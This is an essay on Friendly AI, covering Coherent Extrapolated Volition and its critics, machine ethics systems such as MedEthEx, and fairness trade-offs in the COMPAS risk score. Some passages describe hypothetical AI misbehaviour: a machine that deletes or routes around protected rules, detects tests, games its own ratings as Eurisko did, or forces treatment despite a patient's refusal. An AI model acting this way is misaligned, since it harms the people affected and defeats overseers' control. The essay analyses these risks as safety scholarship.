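Yudkowsky expected extrapolation to remove many disagreements, because some rest on factual mistakes and others on impulses that people would rather not have. He had argued in 2001 that selfishness cancels out across people while altruism adds up, and he also applied this argument to hatred. By this reasoning, the mutual hatred of Catholics and Protestants in Belfast would cancel out, while the love that Gandhi and Martin Luther King both had for everyone would add up.

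However, more thought doesn't always bring people closer together. Baum gives the example of the philosopher David Benatar, who concluded after careful reasoning that having children is wrong because coming into existence harms them. This implies that humanity should die out, which Benatar presumably did not want before he studied the question. His case casts doubt on the assumption that careful thought makes a person's values better, although his conclusion alone would not determine the outcome of CEV, since nearly everyone else would oppose it.

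Under Arbital's version of the proposal, the AI would leave things alone where people's wishes don't cohere. It would save people from a machine that makes paperclips but let them choose their own pizza toppings. Someone with circular tastes, who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms and mushrooms to onions, would still not want poison on the pizza. According to Arbital, if the AI found no agreement on anything, people should first suspect that the programmers had chosen a silly way to extrapolate. That is reasonable if the AI finds no agreement even on a wish as common as staying alive. But if every disagreement is blamed on the method, the claim that people would agree can't be tested.

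The order of the steps may also change the result. Suppose the AI first asks Fred which of his desires should count, and only then helps him understand himself. He may keep his plan to kill Steve because he doesn't see that it comes from hatred. If the AI improves his self-knowledge before asking, he will leave the plan out. Yudkowsky would have allowed a search over two possible orders and over how far to extrapolate, stopping at the first result that made sense. He accepted that different starting points might lead to different stable results, as long as each produced a good place to live.

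Baum describes a related problem in voting, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Three people rank three options:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | A | B | C |
| Y | B | C | A |
| Z | C | A | B |

A beats B by two votes to one, B beats C, and C beats A. If the group starts with A against B and puts the winner against C, it ends up with C. If it starts with B against C and puts the winner against A, it ends up with A. Whoever sets the order therefore determines the result. Better information will not help if these are the three people's considered views. Taking the strength of their wishes into account could break the cycle, but that again requires a common scale.

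### Who gets a say

Baum argues that before any such system can start, its designers must decide whose values to include, how to measure them, and how to combine them. They can't "let the AI figure it out", because the AI's answer depends on these choices. Similarly, men had to vote to let American women vote. Yudkowsky didn't deny that designers must make these choices. He wanted to start with everyone now alive and let them decide whom to add.

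Infants are a hard case even within this group. A six-month-old's parents and genes shape its growth into an adult, but the infant itself has no plan to become one. Yudkowsky feared that if the AI extrapolated only what was in the infant's mind, it might produce a "super-infant" instead of a grown person. He thought most people's volitions would include a wish for infants to grow up normally, but admitted that the moral answer wasn't obvious. Excluding children under fifteen would leave out about a quarter of humanity, by Baum's count.

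Arbital argues against including animals from the start among those whose wishes CEV extrapolates. If people would decide to include them after enough thought, CEV will do so anyway. If people wouldn't, including them would be a mistake that might be permanent. The extrapolated wishes of animals might also be very strange. People who care strongly about animals could still protect them through CEV if most others didn't mind.

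The same reasoning would allow programmers to include only themselves, since their own extrapolated wishes would tell the AI to consult everyone else if that were right. Arbital answers that living people can object to being left out, while animals and the dead cannot (the physicist Leo Szilard "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us"). Because ignoring them would be unkind, it also includes young children and uncontacted tribes, who can't object effectively. The boundary therefore depends partly on fairness and partly on who could cause trouble, and the second reason does not protect those who most need it. Baum worries mainly about future generations, who could vastly outnumber us and would be represented only if living people chose to speak for them.

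Measurement can make as much difference as membership. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount the future, with rates from −6% a year to infinity. At −6%, a benefit of 100 that arrives in ten years is worth

100 / 0.94¹⁰ ≈ 186

today. At an infinite rate it is worth nothing. CEV is supposed to look past such inconsistencies to what people would think on reflection, but it has to start from some measurement of what they think now.

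### Why one decision for everyone

Yudkowsky's earlier "volition-based Friendliness" gave more weight to individual consent, and many readers preferred it. One of them, Christian Rovner, worried that CEV could coerce people who disagreed with the majority. Yudkowsky answered that people who start together can decide to separate later. If they start separately, they may have no way to change the rules between them, in which case any mistake the programmers made in those rules would last forever. He said he would have chosen the individual version if it had been the only one of the two that could be undone.

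Yudkowsky acknowledged the danger to minorities. If 80% of humanity were still selfish after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the other 20%, which he called "a real possibility", or let anyone with a computer create and torture conscious beings. But he refused to build in a list of rights, because he thought that if he wrote down ten, he would get at least three wrong. He expected humanity to add a bill of rights itself, and he left the Last Judge to stop the process if it went badly.

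Arbital later added a safeguard. The AI extrapolates everyone's wishes, then checks whether the project's contributors would approve the result, judging by their own extrapolated wishes. If they would not, the AI tries again, leaving out any part of a person's extrapolated wishes that would have them ignore everyone else if they had the power. If the contributors would reject that too, the AI shuts down. This might prevent a disaster, but it gives the contributors a privilege that the fairness argument seemed to deny them, since Yudkowsky would have to be content for al-Qaeda's programmers and donors to have the same veto.

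Even a small minority could be dangerous under some voting rules. One proposal treats the extrapolated people as a parliament whose members bargain, and if they can't agree, a random member becomes dictator. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that this gives great power to anyone who sincerely wants others to suffer. Suppose such people are 1% of the population, and that the hell they would create is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. If bargaining fails, everyone else can expect

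(0.99 × 1) + (0.01 × −100) = −0.01

This is worse than an empty future, which scores 0. The 1% could therefore demand nearly everything in return for doing no harm. In a 2023 note, Yudkowsky agreed that this rules out starting from a random dictator. He added that anyone who might miss the problem, potentially including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

### Help nobody asked for

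Samantha Atkins objected that CEV would be an alien gift that solved humanity's problems from outside, and asked why humanity shouldn't improve itself instead. Yudkowsky replied that he saw CEV as emergency first aid, which would give people time to grow up. As their decisions came closer to their volitions, their votes would directly decide more matters. He also denied that CEV would have any moral authority. If it did something he disagreed with, he would not be obliged to change his mind, and he didn't want it to argue with people or give them orders.

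In the meantime, however, the AI might overrule people's present wishes. Yudkowsky wrote that if people would predictably scream later, the rules would change now. He would not believe a politician who claimed to follow Fred's volition while Fred protested, because politicians predict badly and enjoy power. An AI might have neither fault, but Fred can't check this. When the AI acts on wishes further from people's current ones, they have to take its word that they would agree.

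### Bostrom's alternatives and a later role for CEV

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom described CEV as a form of "indirect normativity", in which designers specify a process for finding the AI's values instead of choosing the values themselves. He also considered telling the AI to do whatever is morally right and relying on its intelligence to discover what that is. This avoids the risk that humanity's extrapolated wishes are wicked, but it assumes that moral facts exist, and those facts might require sacrifices that almost nobody wants. He therefore considered combining the two by having the AI follow humanity's extrapolated wishes except where that would be morally impermissible, though the AI would still need to know what "impermissible" means.

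Yudkowsky came to regard CEV as a goal for a later machine. According to Arbital, the first advanced AI should probably carry out only limited tasks, and its makers could use it to remove the immediate danger. CEV would guide what to do after that. Even CEV's terms, such as "know more", seem to depend on human values. The makers might first need an AI that learns goals, then use it to build one that does what they know they mean, and only then tell that one to carry out CEV. Arbital describes getting all this right on the first attempt as improbable.

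This advice postpones the problem. A critic of CEV argues in the discussion of *a problem shared by many different alignment targets* that success with an instruction-following AI would not stop someone from later building one that rules on behalf of a group. If CEV is a bad goal, people need to find that out before they can implement it.

### Recent criticism, 2024 to 2026

Researchers still discuss CEV, mostly to explain why they prefer something else. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) objects to the idea that there are correct values for us to discover. It grants that careful versions of CEV allow for great uncertainty, but argues that they still put an imagined agreement above the views people actually hold. Yudkowsky's essay on CEV is less committed to discovery than this suggests. He called a single unifying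 moral theory quite unlikely and expected people to find the answer "by making the decision". But he did let extrapolated decisions override actual ones, so the paper's criticism on that point still holds.

*Positive Alignment* (2026) treats CEV as a forerunner of its own proposal to build AI that helps people flourish, but it does not assume that we can extrapolate human flourishing to one coherent endpoint. It is also written for a world with many AI systems and many groups with different aims, whereas Yudkowsky planned for one superintelligence that would shape the future. CEV therefore gives little guidance to a company whose AI is one of many.

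In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum (not the Seth Baum quoted above) and Slavkovik distinguish moral aggregation, which deals with competing values and uncertainty, from social aggregation, which combines the views of different people. CEV needs both, because it has to reconcile Fred's conflicting desires before it can reconcile Fred with everyone else. A method that works well for one task may work badly for the other.

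Seth Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that people could bias an AI by manipulating the values of the society it learns from. A perfect extrapolation would resist some of this manipulation, since a belief that depends on propaganda should disappear once people know more. But a real system might only approximate CEV from what people now say and do, in which case it would learn the propaganda too.

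*Position* (2026) proposes a minimum standard of honesty, accuracy, competence and lawfulness for AI, with room for different values above it. Its main objection to CEV is that it is "volitional all the way down", so the only limit on what the AI may do is what idealized people would want. The AI would tell a kind lie if it concluded that they would approve, which *Position* would forbid regardless. *Position* also points out that we can check an AI's accuracy today, but nobody can check an extrapolation of humanity's wishes. These are practical advantages, but a fixed minimum can contain the errors of its time, which Yudkowsky wanted extrapolation to catch. For example, a rule of lawfulness would have required an American AI in 1850 to help return people who had escaped from slavery.

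## How Friendly AI differs from machine ethics

Yudkowsky proposed CEV for a machine powerful enough to shape everyone's future. In the same decade, computer scientists and philosophers started machine ethics, a field that tries to enable machines to make moral decisions. They had much weaker machines in mind, such as a hospital adviser or a household robot, and wanted these machines to decide well in the situations they would meet, with people still in charge. Friendly AI researchers asked whether a moral rule would still have good results if a far more capable machine followed it and could rewrite it.

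### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

The philosopher James Moor gave machine ethics its usual vocabulary in 2006 and later summarized it for general readers in Philosophy Now's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*. He distinguished four kinds of agent, and one machine may be more than one of them:

- An ethical impact agent has moral consequences, whatever its purpose. Moor's example was a robot jockey for camel races in Qatar, which replaced enslaved boys.
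- An implicit ethical agent reacts well to certain situations because its designers built the reaction in, as with an aircraft's autopilot.
- An explicit ethical agent has general principles and fits them to different situations.
- A full ethical agent makes moral judgments about a wide variety of situations and can often justify them, as an ordinary adult does.

The categories are still in use. Czyszczoń (2025) considered whether they can help regulators in light of the European Union's AI Act.

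Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, wanted to build explicit agents. A machine that can cite a principle can explain its decision, and people can check whether the principle is any good. The Andersons thought a machine might need consciousness and free will to deserve blame for an action, but not to choose the right action.

### Top-down and bottom-up designs

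Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen described the main ways to build a machine that makes moral decisions in a 2008 paper with Iva Smit and in their book *Moral Machines*. In a top-down design, programmers choose an ethical theory and turn it into an algorithm. In a bottom-up design, the machine learns from examples or rewards, or programmers breed generations of programs and keep those that behave best. A hybrid design starts with some principles and refines them through experience.

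The best-known top-down design is Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. They forbid a robot to injure a human or let one come to harm through inaction, and require it to obey orders unless this would break the first law and to protect itself unless this would break either of the others. In the 1942 story "Runaround", a robot on Mercury is casually ordered to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool. Its makers had strengthened its self-protection because it was expensive, so it circles the pool at the distance where obedience and self-protection balance. Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, called the laws a plot device, since Asimov would have had no stories if they worked well.

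Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, described a real top-down program called Jeremy. It applies Jeremy Bentham's theory that the right action produces the most pleasure, after subtracting displeasure. A user rates how each action would affect each person, from −2 to 2, and how likely this is, which counts as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. Jeremy multiplies the two numbers for each person and adds up the results. Suppose someone could kill one person to save five, and the user gives survival a 2 and death a −2, all very likely. Killing scores

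(5 × 2 × 0.8) − (1 × 2 × 0.8) = 6.4

and refusing to kill scores −6.4. Jeremy therefore recommends the killing, which most people think is wrong. The program does the sum correctly, so the fault lies in the theory.

### A patient who refuses an antibiotic

The Andersons and Armen preferred a theory by the philosopher W. D. Ross, who listed seven duties, such as keeping promises and not causing harm. Each duty is binding unless another outweighs it. Ross left people to settle conflicts between duties by intuition, but the team wanted a machine to learn how to settle them.

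Their program, MedEthEx, deals with one kind of conflict, in which a competent adult refuses a treatment and a health worker must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. The program considers three duties: nonmaleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence (doing good) and respect for the patient's autonomy.

In one case, a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure an infection likely to kill him. He has long-standing religious beliefs that forbid medication. The team scored the two actions on a scale from −2, a serious violation of a duty, to +2, full satisfaction:

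| | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept his decision | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| Try again | +2 | +2 | −1 |

If we simply add the scores, trying again gets 3 and accepting the refusal gets −2. But the team held that the worker should accept the refusal, because the patient understands his situation and the decision concerns his own body.

Giving autonomy more weight doesn't solve the problem. In another case, a patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he is free of cancer. The team thought the worker should try again. Trying again scores +1, +1 and −1, and accepting scores −1, −1 and +1. Let n, b and a be the weights of nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy. The two verdicts require:

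- Antibiotic: 3a > 4n + 4b, so a must be more than 1.33 × (n + b)
- Chemotherapy: 2n + 2b > 2a, so a must be less than n + b

No positive weights satisfy both. Anderson and colleagues therefore used inductive logic programming, a method that learns logical rules from examples. The program starts with a rule under which any action beats any other, then narrows it until it fits the correct verdicts and excludes the reversed ones. After four cases it had learned the rule below. To compare two actions, it subtracts the second action's scores from the first's. The first action wins if the differences satisfy at least one row:

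| Row | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | any | 3 or more |
| 2 | −1 or more | −3 or more | −1 or more |
| 3 | 1 or more | any | −2 or more |
| 4 | any | 3 or more | −2 or more |

In the antibiotic case, accepting the patient's decision scores 2 − (−1) = 3 points higher on autonomy than trying again, so accepting is preferred under row 1. In general, the worker should try again only if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some preventable harm or lose a large benefit.

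There are only 18 possible cases of this kind. The rule calls for accepting the refusal in 11 and trying again in 7, and the team reported that it gave the right answer in the 14 cases not used for training. They took the right answers from a book on medical decisions and from their own ethicist, so the test measured agreement with a small group of experts. A person also has to decide whether a refusal is autonomous before the program can start, and that may be the hardest part of the case.

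The Andersons later used the same rule in EthEl, a system that reminds elderly patients to take their medication and decides when a refusal is serious enough to tell a doctor. EthEl acts on the rule directly instead of advising a person who does.

### The same rule in a more capable machine

MedEthEx compares two actions that people have already thought of. A more capable machine would find others. Suppose a patient refuses the antibiotic because of a false rumor, so his decision is not fully autonomous, and another conversation probably won't help. The machine adds the option of treating him by force. With made-up scores, its choices are:

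| | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | −2 | −2 | +1 |
| Try again | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Treat by force | +2 | +2 | −2 |

Under row 3, trying again beats accepting, and force beats trying again. But accepting beats force under row 1, because accepting leads by 3 on autonomy. The machine therefore has no best choice, like Omohundro's traveler, who keeps paying to go around in a circle.

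The MedEthEx team excluded forced treatment from its cases, so this is not a mistake in the program. They also planned to correct the rule whenever a new case showed it was wrong, and an ethicist could easily teach the program to reject force. That works as long as people see the new case before the machine acts on it. Omohundro expected a self-improving machine to remove such inconsistencies itself, and it might do so by deciding that force is acceptable.

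A machine that tried to get high scores could also change the patient instead of the decision. It might talk the religious man out of his faith before he fell ill, so that he would take the drug and no duties would conflict. MedEthEx wouldn't do this because it only sorts the cases that people give it and doesn't try to bring about high scores.

The right answer may also differ between the two approaches. Anderson and colleagues treated the religious refusal as autonomous and a refusal based on a rumor as less autonomous. An AI following CEV would have to work out what people would decide if they knew more, and knowing more might change their religious beliefs as well as their belief in a rumor. The AI might therefore overrule a refusal that a doctor has to accept, unless humanity's extrapolated wishes protected such refusals.

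### Four assumptions that may stop holding

In *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence*, Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) used a distinction from Gary Drescher to explain why methods like these might fail in more powerful machines. A situation-action machine follows rules for responding to particular inputs, so its goals are only implicit in the rules. A choice machine has explicit values for outcomes and looks for actions that achieve them, which lets it handle situations nobody foresaw. MedEthEx is close to the situation-action end.

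They argued that rules of this kind work only because designers can count on certain facts staying fixed. They listed four, with what a designer would need if each stopped being true:

| What machine ethics assumes | What the designer needs otherwise |
|---|---|
| People design the machine, and it cannot alter its own architecture | Goals that the machine will not want to rewrite |
| People are stronger, so they can give it reasons to cooperate | A machine that wants the same outcomes as people for their own sake |
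| Tests closely resemble the conditions of use | Motives that stay harmless as its knowledge, abilities and incentives change |
| Designers improve it in small steps, under supervision | Goals that are already good when its abilities jump |

Shulman and colleagues granted that these assumptions suit the near future well. They wanted machine ethicists to start on the harder problem early because nobody knew when it would become urgent. One assumption can also fail while another holds. For example, progress may be gradual, but tests may become unreliable because the machine can detect when it is being tested.

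*Which consequentialism?*, a companion paper by Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009), warned that a machine built on a consequentialist theory, which judges actions by their results, might behave very differently from people who hold the same theory. The machine may lack the feelings that help people interpret a principle sensibly.

### Muehlhauser and Helm's genie

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, tested moral theories by imagining a "Golem Genie". It is unstoppably powerful and takes instructions literally. You have fifty years to give it a set of moral principles, which it will then enforce throughout the universe forever. They expected bad results from each theory they tried:

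- If its goal is to maximize pleasure, it may fill the universe with tiny minds that repeat one perfect experience.
- If its goal is to minimize suffering, it can kill everyone painlessly.
- If its goal is to satisfy people's desires, it has to deal with wishes that contradict one another. It may be easier to rewire everyone to want nothing except to lie quietly on the ground.
- If programmers add rules outside its goals, it will treat them as obstacles. It could delete them, or build another machine that doesn't have them.
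- If programmers put "do not harm humans" inside its goals, they must define "harm" and "humans". If harm means pain, the difficulties with pleasure return.
- If it learns ethics from examples, it may pick up the wrong pattern, as in the story of the Army's tanks.

The test assumes that our dislike of a result counts against the theory. Someone who believes that only pleasure matters might accept the universe of tiny minds. The test also assumes that the machine will apply the theory literally, which Loosemore denied. Muehlhauser and Helm named thirteen theories that they had no space to test, including Ross's duties as the Andersons used them, and invited readers to test them. The circle of choices in the forced-treatment example suggests that MedEthEx's version of those duties would fail the test as it stands.

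In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox (2014) proposed replacing much of machine ethics with a science of safety engineering for machines that maximize what humans value. They called it misguided to treat all intelligent machines as moral agents or give them rights, and they also rejected attempts to limit the damage by constraining a machine's behavior. Engineers' habit of asking how a design will fail is useful here. But a machine that maximizes human values needs a specification of those values, and providing one is still the hardest problem under the new name.

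### Critics of the Friendly AI approach

Mark Waser thought the Friendly AI program had neglected what makes people behave well. In his view, cheating is often the rational choice, and a moral sense built from emotions such as guilt and shame holds us back. *Implementing a Safe "Seed" Self* (Waser, 2014) proposed a machine with emotions that it cannot modify. These emotions would support a top-down goal, taken from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's description of morality, of restraining selfishness and making cooperative social life possible.

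Waser wanted to protect a machine's conscience from changes by the machine itself, and he cited Eurisko, Lenat's program that rewrote its own rules, as an example. One rule earned nearly the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable discovery. Eurisko's rules could reach any safeguard in the program, so Lenat's team added a small piece of code that none of the rules could change.

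People can't remove their guilt at will because they don't know how to edit their brains. A machine that understands its own code may find a way around the protected part, or build a successor without it. Waser also expected any intelligent machine to learn that selfishness provokes retaliation, but he acknowledged the reply that a sufficiently powerful machine would have nothing to fear from it. His better point is that some machine has to judge what the patient's refusal means. Keeping a goal stable through many rewrites doesn't teach a machine how to make that judgment.

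Other critics thought the program's philosophy was thin. In 2011 Adam Keiper and Ari Schulman, editors of *The New Atlantis*, argued that more computing power cannot solve moral problems. In their view, a machine could calculate the friendly action only if it had great powers of prediction and people were certain, and agreed, about how to value the outcomes. Yudkowsky had proposed CEV to handle such disagreement, but it too needs a common scale for people's wishes.

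In 2020, Robert James Boyles and Jeremiah Joven Joaquin made a more specific objection to Muehlhauser and Bostrom's suggestion that an AI might work out the values people would have under better conditions. They argued that there are infinitely many such conditions to program in, that it is hard to say what the better values would be, and that there is no clear connection between the conditions and those values. A programmer could avoid an infinite list by writing a general procedure, as chess programmers do. But the missing connection is a real difficulty, because people who know more and think faster may just become better at defending what they already wanted.

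### Archimedes and the limits of our own ethics

Bostrom and Yudkowsky's chapter treats Friendly AI as part of machine ethics. It starts with algorithms that approve mortgages, then moves on to machines that work in situations their designers never imagined. A toaster is designed with bread in mind, and it may catch fire if a user puts in a cloth. Because the designers of a general AI cannot foresee every situation it will face, Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought that designers would have to check what the machine is trying to do, and that moral thinking would itself become something to engineer.

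Bostrom and Yudkowsky called building an AI that becomes more ethical than its makers perhaps the ultimate challenge of machine ethics. They illustrated it with Archimedes. Suppose he could have built a lasting AI with the moral code of ancient Greece, which accepted slavery. We would not want him to do that, or to give the AI an improved version of Greek ethics. Changing its values at random would be no better, because most such changes would be foolish. We would want him to choose a method that could recognize later moral changes as progress, even though he couldn't foresee them.

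The example shows why Yudkowsky was not satisfied with a machine that agrees with experts. MedEthEx can learn only what ethicists already accept. But a hospital has good reason to prefer such a machine, because if a machine gave answers that no ethicist accepted, the staff couldn't tell whether it had made moral progress or malfunctioned.

### The moral status of machines

The chapter also considers what people might owe to machines. Something has moral status if it counts morally in its own right. Bostrom and Yudkowsky linked moral status to sentience, the capacity to feel, and sapience, which includes self-awareness and responding to reasons. They thought an AI able to suffer would have some moral status, and one that also had the sapience of a normal adult would have the same moral status as a person. They wrote that people widely agreed the AI systems of the time had no moral status.

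Bostrom and Yudkowsky proposed two principles for minds that function alike and have the same conscious experience: it makes no moral difference whether they run on neurons or silicon, or whether they came about by birth or design. They also suggested that an AI's creators might have special duties to it, as parents have to their children. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* goes further, concluding that we would probably owe more to human-grade AIs than to human strangers.

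Familiar rules may not fit such minds. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagined copying a human mind onto a computer that runs it a thousand times faster. If a court sentences this mind to four years in prison by the clock on the wall, it will experience 4,000 years. If the court means four years of experience, the sentence will be over in about a day and a half. Reproduction raises a similar problem. A mind that copies itself once an hour, and whose copies do the same, would number

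2²⁴ = 16,777,216

after one day. Society could not let everyone have as many children as they liked and also promise to support every child. The early Friendly AI program had said little about whether a machine built to serve people might have interests of its own. Waser complained that CEV serves only humankind, and he wanted a morality that gives equal consideration to every intelligent self.

### Friendliness in Aristotle's sense

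In "Friendly AI", published in *Ethics and Information Technology*, the philosophers Barbro Fröding and Martin Peterson used the program's name for a different subject, friendship between people and AI. They started from Aristotle's view that friends wish each other well and know that they do. The AI systems they had in mind could not return anyone's goodwill, so they did not think people could be true friends with them. They recommended "as-if friendship", in which a social AI imitates enough of a good friend's behavior to have a good influence on its user.

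Fröding and Peterson worried that someone who spends all day giving orders to a submissive assistant may develop bad habits toward people. By their standard, a flattering chatbot fails because a good friend sometimes disagrees. They were writing about how near-future systems should behave toward users, and did not try to solve the Singularity Institute's problem of keeping a far more capable machine safe.

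### Language models as moral advisers

Language models now do much of the work that MedEthEx left to people. *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* (2025) compares three language models with a panel of physicians on cases about patient autonomy. In a sample case, a 79-year-old man who previously had a heart attack refuses help for chest pain. He is distressed but knows who he is, where he is and what day it is. The question is whether the ambulance crew should take him to the hospital.

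A MedEthEx user would first have to decide whether pain had left the patient's refusal less than fully autonomous, then enter the scores. A language model can take a description of the case in ordinary English and generate a discussion of the pain, the risk and the law. It can do the same for a case about a broken promise or a stolen bicycle, with no new training by ethicists.

The Andersons had wanted to test a moral machine against a trained ethicist instead of an average person. Danica Dillion and colleagues made a similar comparison in a 2025 study. Americans rated advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column by a professional philosopher. The raters were members of the public, so the study measured how good the advice seemed to them, and fluent writing may have raised GPT-4o's ratings.

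Another 2025 study, by Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder, found weaknesses that such ratings can miss. Language models favored inaction over action more strongly than people did. Most of the models also leaned toward answering "no", so their advice could flip when the researchers reworded the question. MedEthEx doesn't have this problem because its only input is the scores, but it can handle only 18 cases.

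These models don't fit neatly into Moor's categories. They discuss principles as an explicit agent would, and their range is closer to that of a full agent. However, nobody can read the rule a model followed, as the Andersons could with MedEthEx, and the reason a model gives for an answer may not be what produced it.

Language models have come much closer to broad moral judgment than the machine ethicists of 2006 could with hand-entered scores. Friendly AI researchers also wanted to know how a machine would act when its own success depended on the answer to a moral question. A model that advises the ambulance crew mainly needs good judgment. But if a model ran the ambulance service, and its developers had trained it to raise survival rates, it might understand the man's right to refuse and still find ways around it. Asking the model for a verdict on his case would not reveal whether it would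 do that.

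## How Friendly AI differs from the ethics of AI in use

Unlike machine ethics, most of what is now called AI ethics concerns the effects on people of systems that courts, employers and companies already use. A program that approves mortgages can treat applicants unfairly even if it contains no moral principles and nobody intended it to.

This kind of AI ethics grew quickly after about 2016. Its two main conferences, AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) and Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), began in 2018. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, sorted the titles and abstracts of the 1,770 papers that the conferences had published by July 2025. Far more papers dealt with discrimination than with any other risk. Others covered how people can challenge automated decisions, who is liable when those decisions go wrong, and what companies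 may do with personal data they collected without consent.

In one of the field's best-known studies, from 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Gebru later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which, according to TIME, also studies how far the technology industry depends on poorly paid workers, many of them in the Global South.

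Power is another theme. In Tech Policy Press's *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the editors of a special journal issue complain that a few wealthy industrialists limit what researchers can say in mainstream computer science publications.

### The COMPAS risk score

The field's most famous case concerns COMPAS, a program that the company Northpointe sold to American courts. In Broward County, Florida, most people booked into jail answer a questionnaire, and COMPAS gives each of them a score from 1 to 10 for their risk of committing another crime. The county uses the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

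The journalists behind ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) got the scores through a public records request. They matched them with criminal records to see whom the police had arrested for a new offense within two years. They counted scores of 5 and above as "higher risk":

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
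| No new arrest, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |

Among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had given a higher score to 45% of black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% of white defendants (349 of 1,488). The opposite error was more common for white defendants, as 48% of those who were arrested again had a low score, compared with 28% of the black defendants who were. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against black people.

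Northpointe replied that a higher score meant much the same for black and white defendants. Among those with higher scores, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how ProPublica had put its data together. A simple correction lowers the overall rate of new arrests from 45.1% to 36.2% but hardly changes the two error rates, so the disagreement with Northpointe remained.

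### Why both sides were right

ProPublica and Northpointe were using different tests of fairness, and no realistic score could have passed both. A small example shows why. Take two groups of 100 people. In group A, 50 people will reoffend, and in group B, 30 will. A score sorts everyone into "high" and "low":

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 75 people, of whom 45 reoffend | 25 people, of whom 15 reoffend |
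| Low score | 25 people, of whom 5 reoffend | 75 people, of whom 15 reoffend |

This score is calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponds to the same risk in both groups. A high score means a 60% risk, and a low score a 20% risk. But the score wrongly labels harmless people as high risk much more often in group A (30 of 50, or 60%) than in group B (10 of 70, or 14%).

Suppose the designers insist on equal error rates. Their new score labels 60% of reoffenders and 20% of everyone else as high risk in both groups. In group A, 30 reoffenders and 10 others get a high score, so a high score means a 75% risk of reoffending. In group B, 18 reoffenders and 14 others get one, so it means a 56% risk. A judge who knows this has a reason to treat two people with the same score differently because of their group.

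Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, put the conflict into one equation. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends. Let PPV be the share of high scorers who reoffend, FNR the share of reoffenders with a low score, and FPR the share of harmless people with a high score. Then

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

This follows from counting. The reoffenders with a high score make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group. Multiplying by (1 − PPV) / PPV gives the harmless people who share their score, and dividing by 1 − p turns that into a share of all harmless people. For group A, the first score gives

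0.5 / 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.6

If two groups have the same positive predictive value and the same false negative rate but reoffend at different rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the score labels only reoffenders as high risk or misses all of them. In the Broward data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general result for scores with any number of levels. Their three conditions were calibration in each group, the same average score for reoffenders in both groups, and the same average score for non-reoffenders in both groups. A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or both groups reoffend at the same rate. A score that nearly meets them must nearly fit one of those two cases. The result holds whether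 a program or a human judge assigns the scores.

### A small problem of value specification

A programmer told to "treat both groups fairly" has to choose among several conflicting interpretations. The proof doesn't establish which one to choose. Chouldechova wrote that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

A false alarm keeps a harmless person in jail, and it seems wrong for this to happen to harmless people in one group twice as often as in another. But *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. One problem is that the rate depends on who else is in the group. Suppose the police start arresting another 50 people from group A for trivial reasons, and all of them get a low score and never reoffend. The false positive rate in group A falls from 60% (30 in 50) to 30% (30 in 100), but nobody who was already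 in the group has received a better score.

COMPAS's critics and defenders both judged it by new arrests, because nobody has a record of every crime. If the police patrol one neighborhood more heavily, they will arrest more people there for the same conduct. A program could then predict arrests accurately and still be wrong about who is dangerous, much like the network in the story about the Army's tanks.

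A more intelligent program would reduce this conflict, since a perfect predictor satisfies all three of Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions. But a judge would still have to decide whether it is right to jail someone for a crime they haven't yet committed.

AI ethics therefore has its own version of the problem that Yudkowsky called the hard part of Friendly AI, but deals with it differently. Journalists could audit COMPAS because Florida has strong open-records laws. Northpointe responded publicly, and outside researchers found the mistake in ProPublica's data. Legislators can decide what courts may do with such scores. Chouldechova noted in 2017 that Pennsylvania and Virginia allowed judges to use them in sentencing. If people change their minds about what is fair, they can change the rule or stop using the program.

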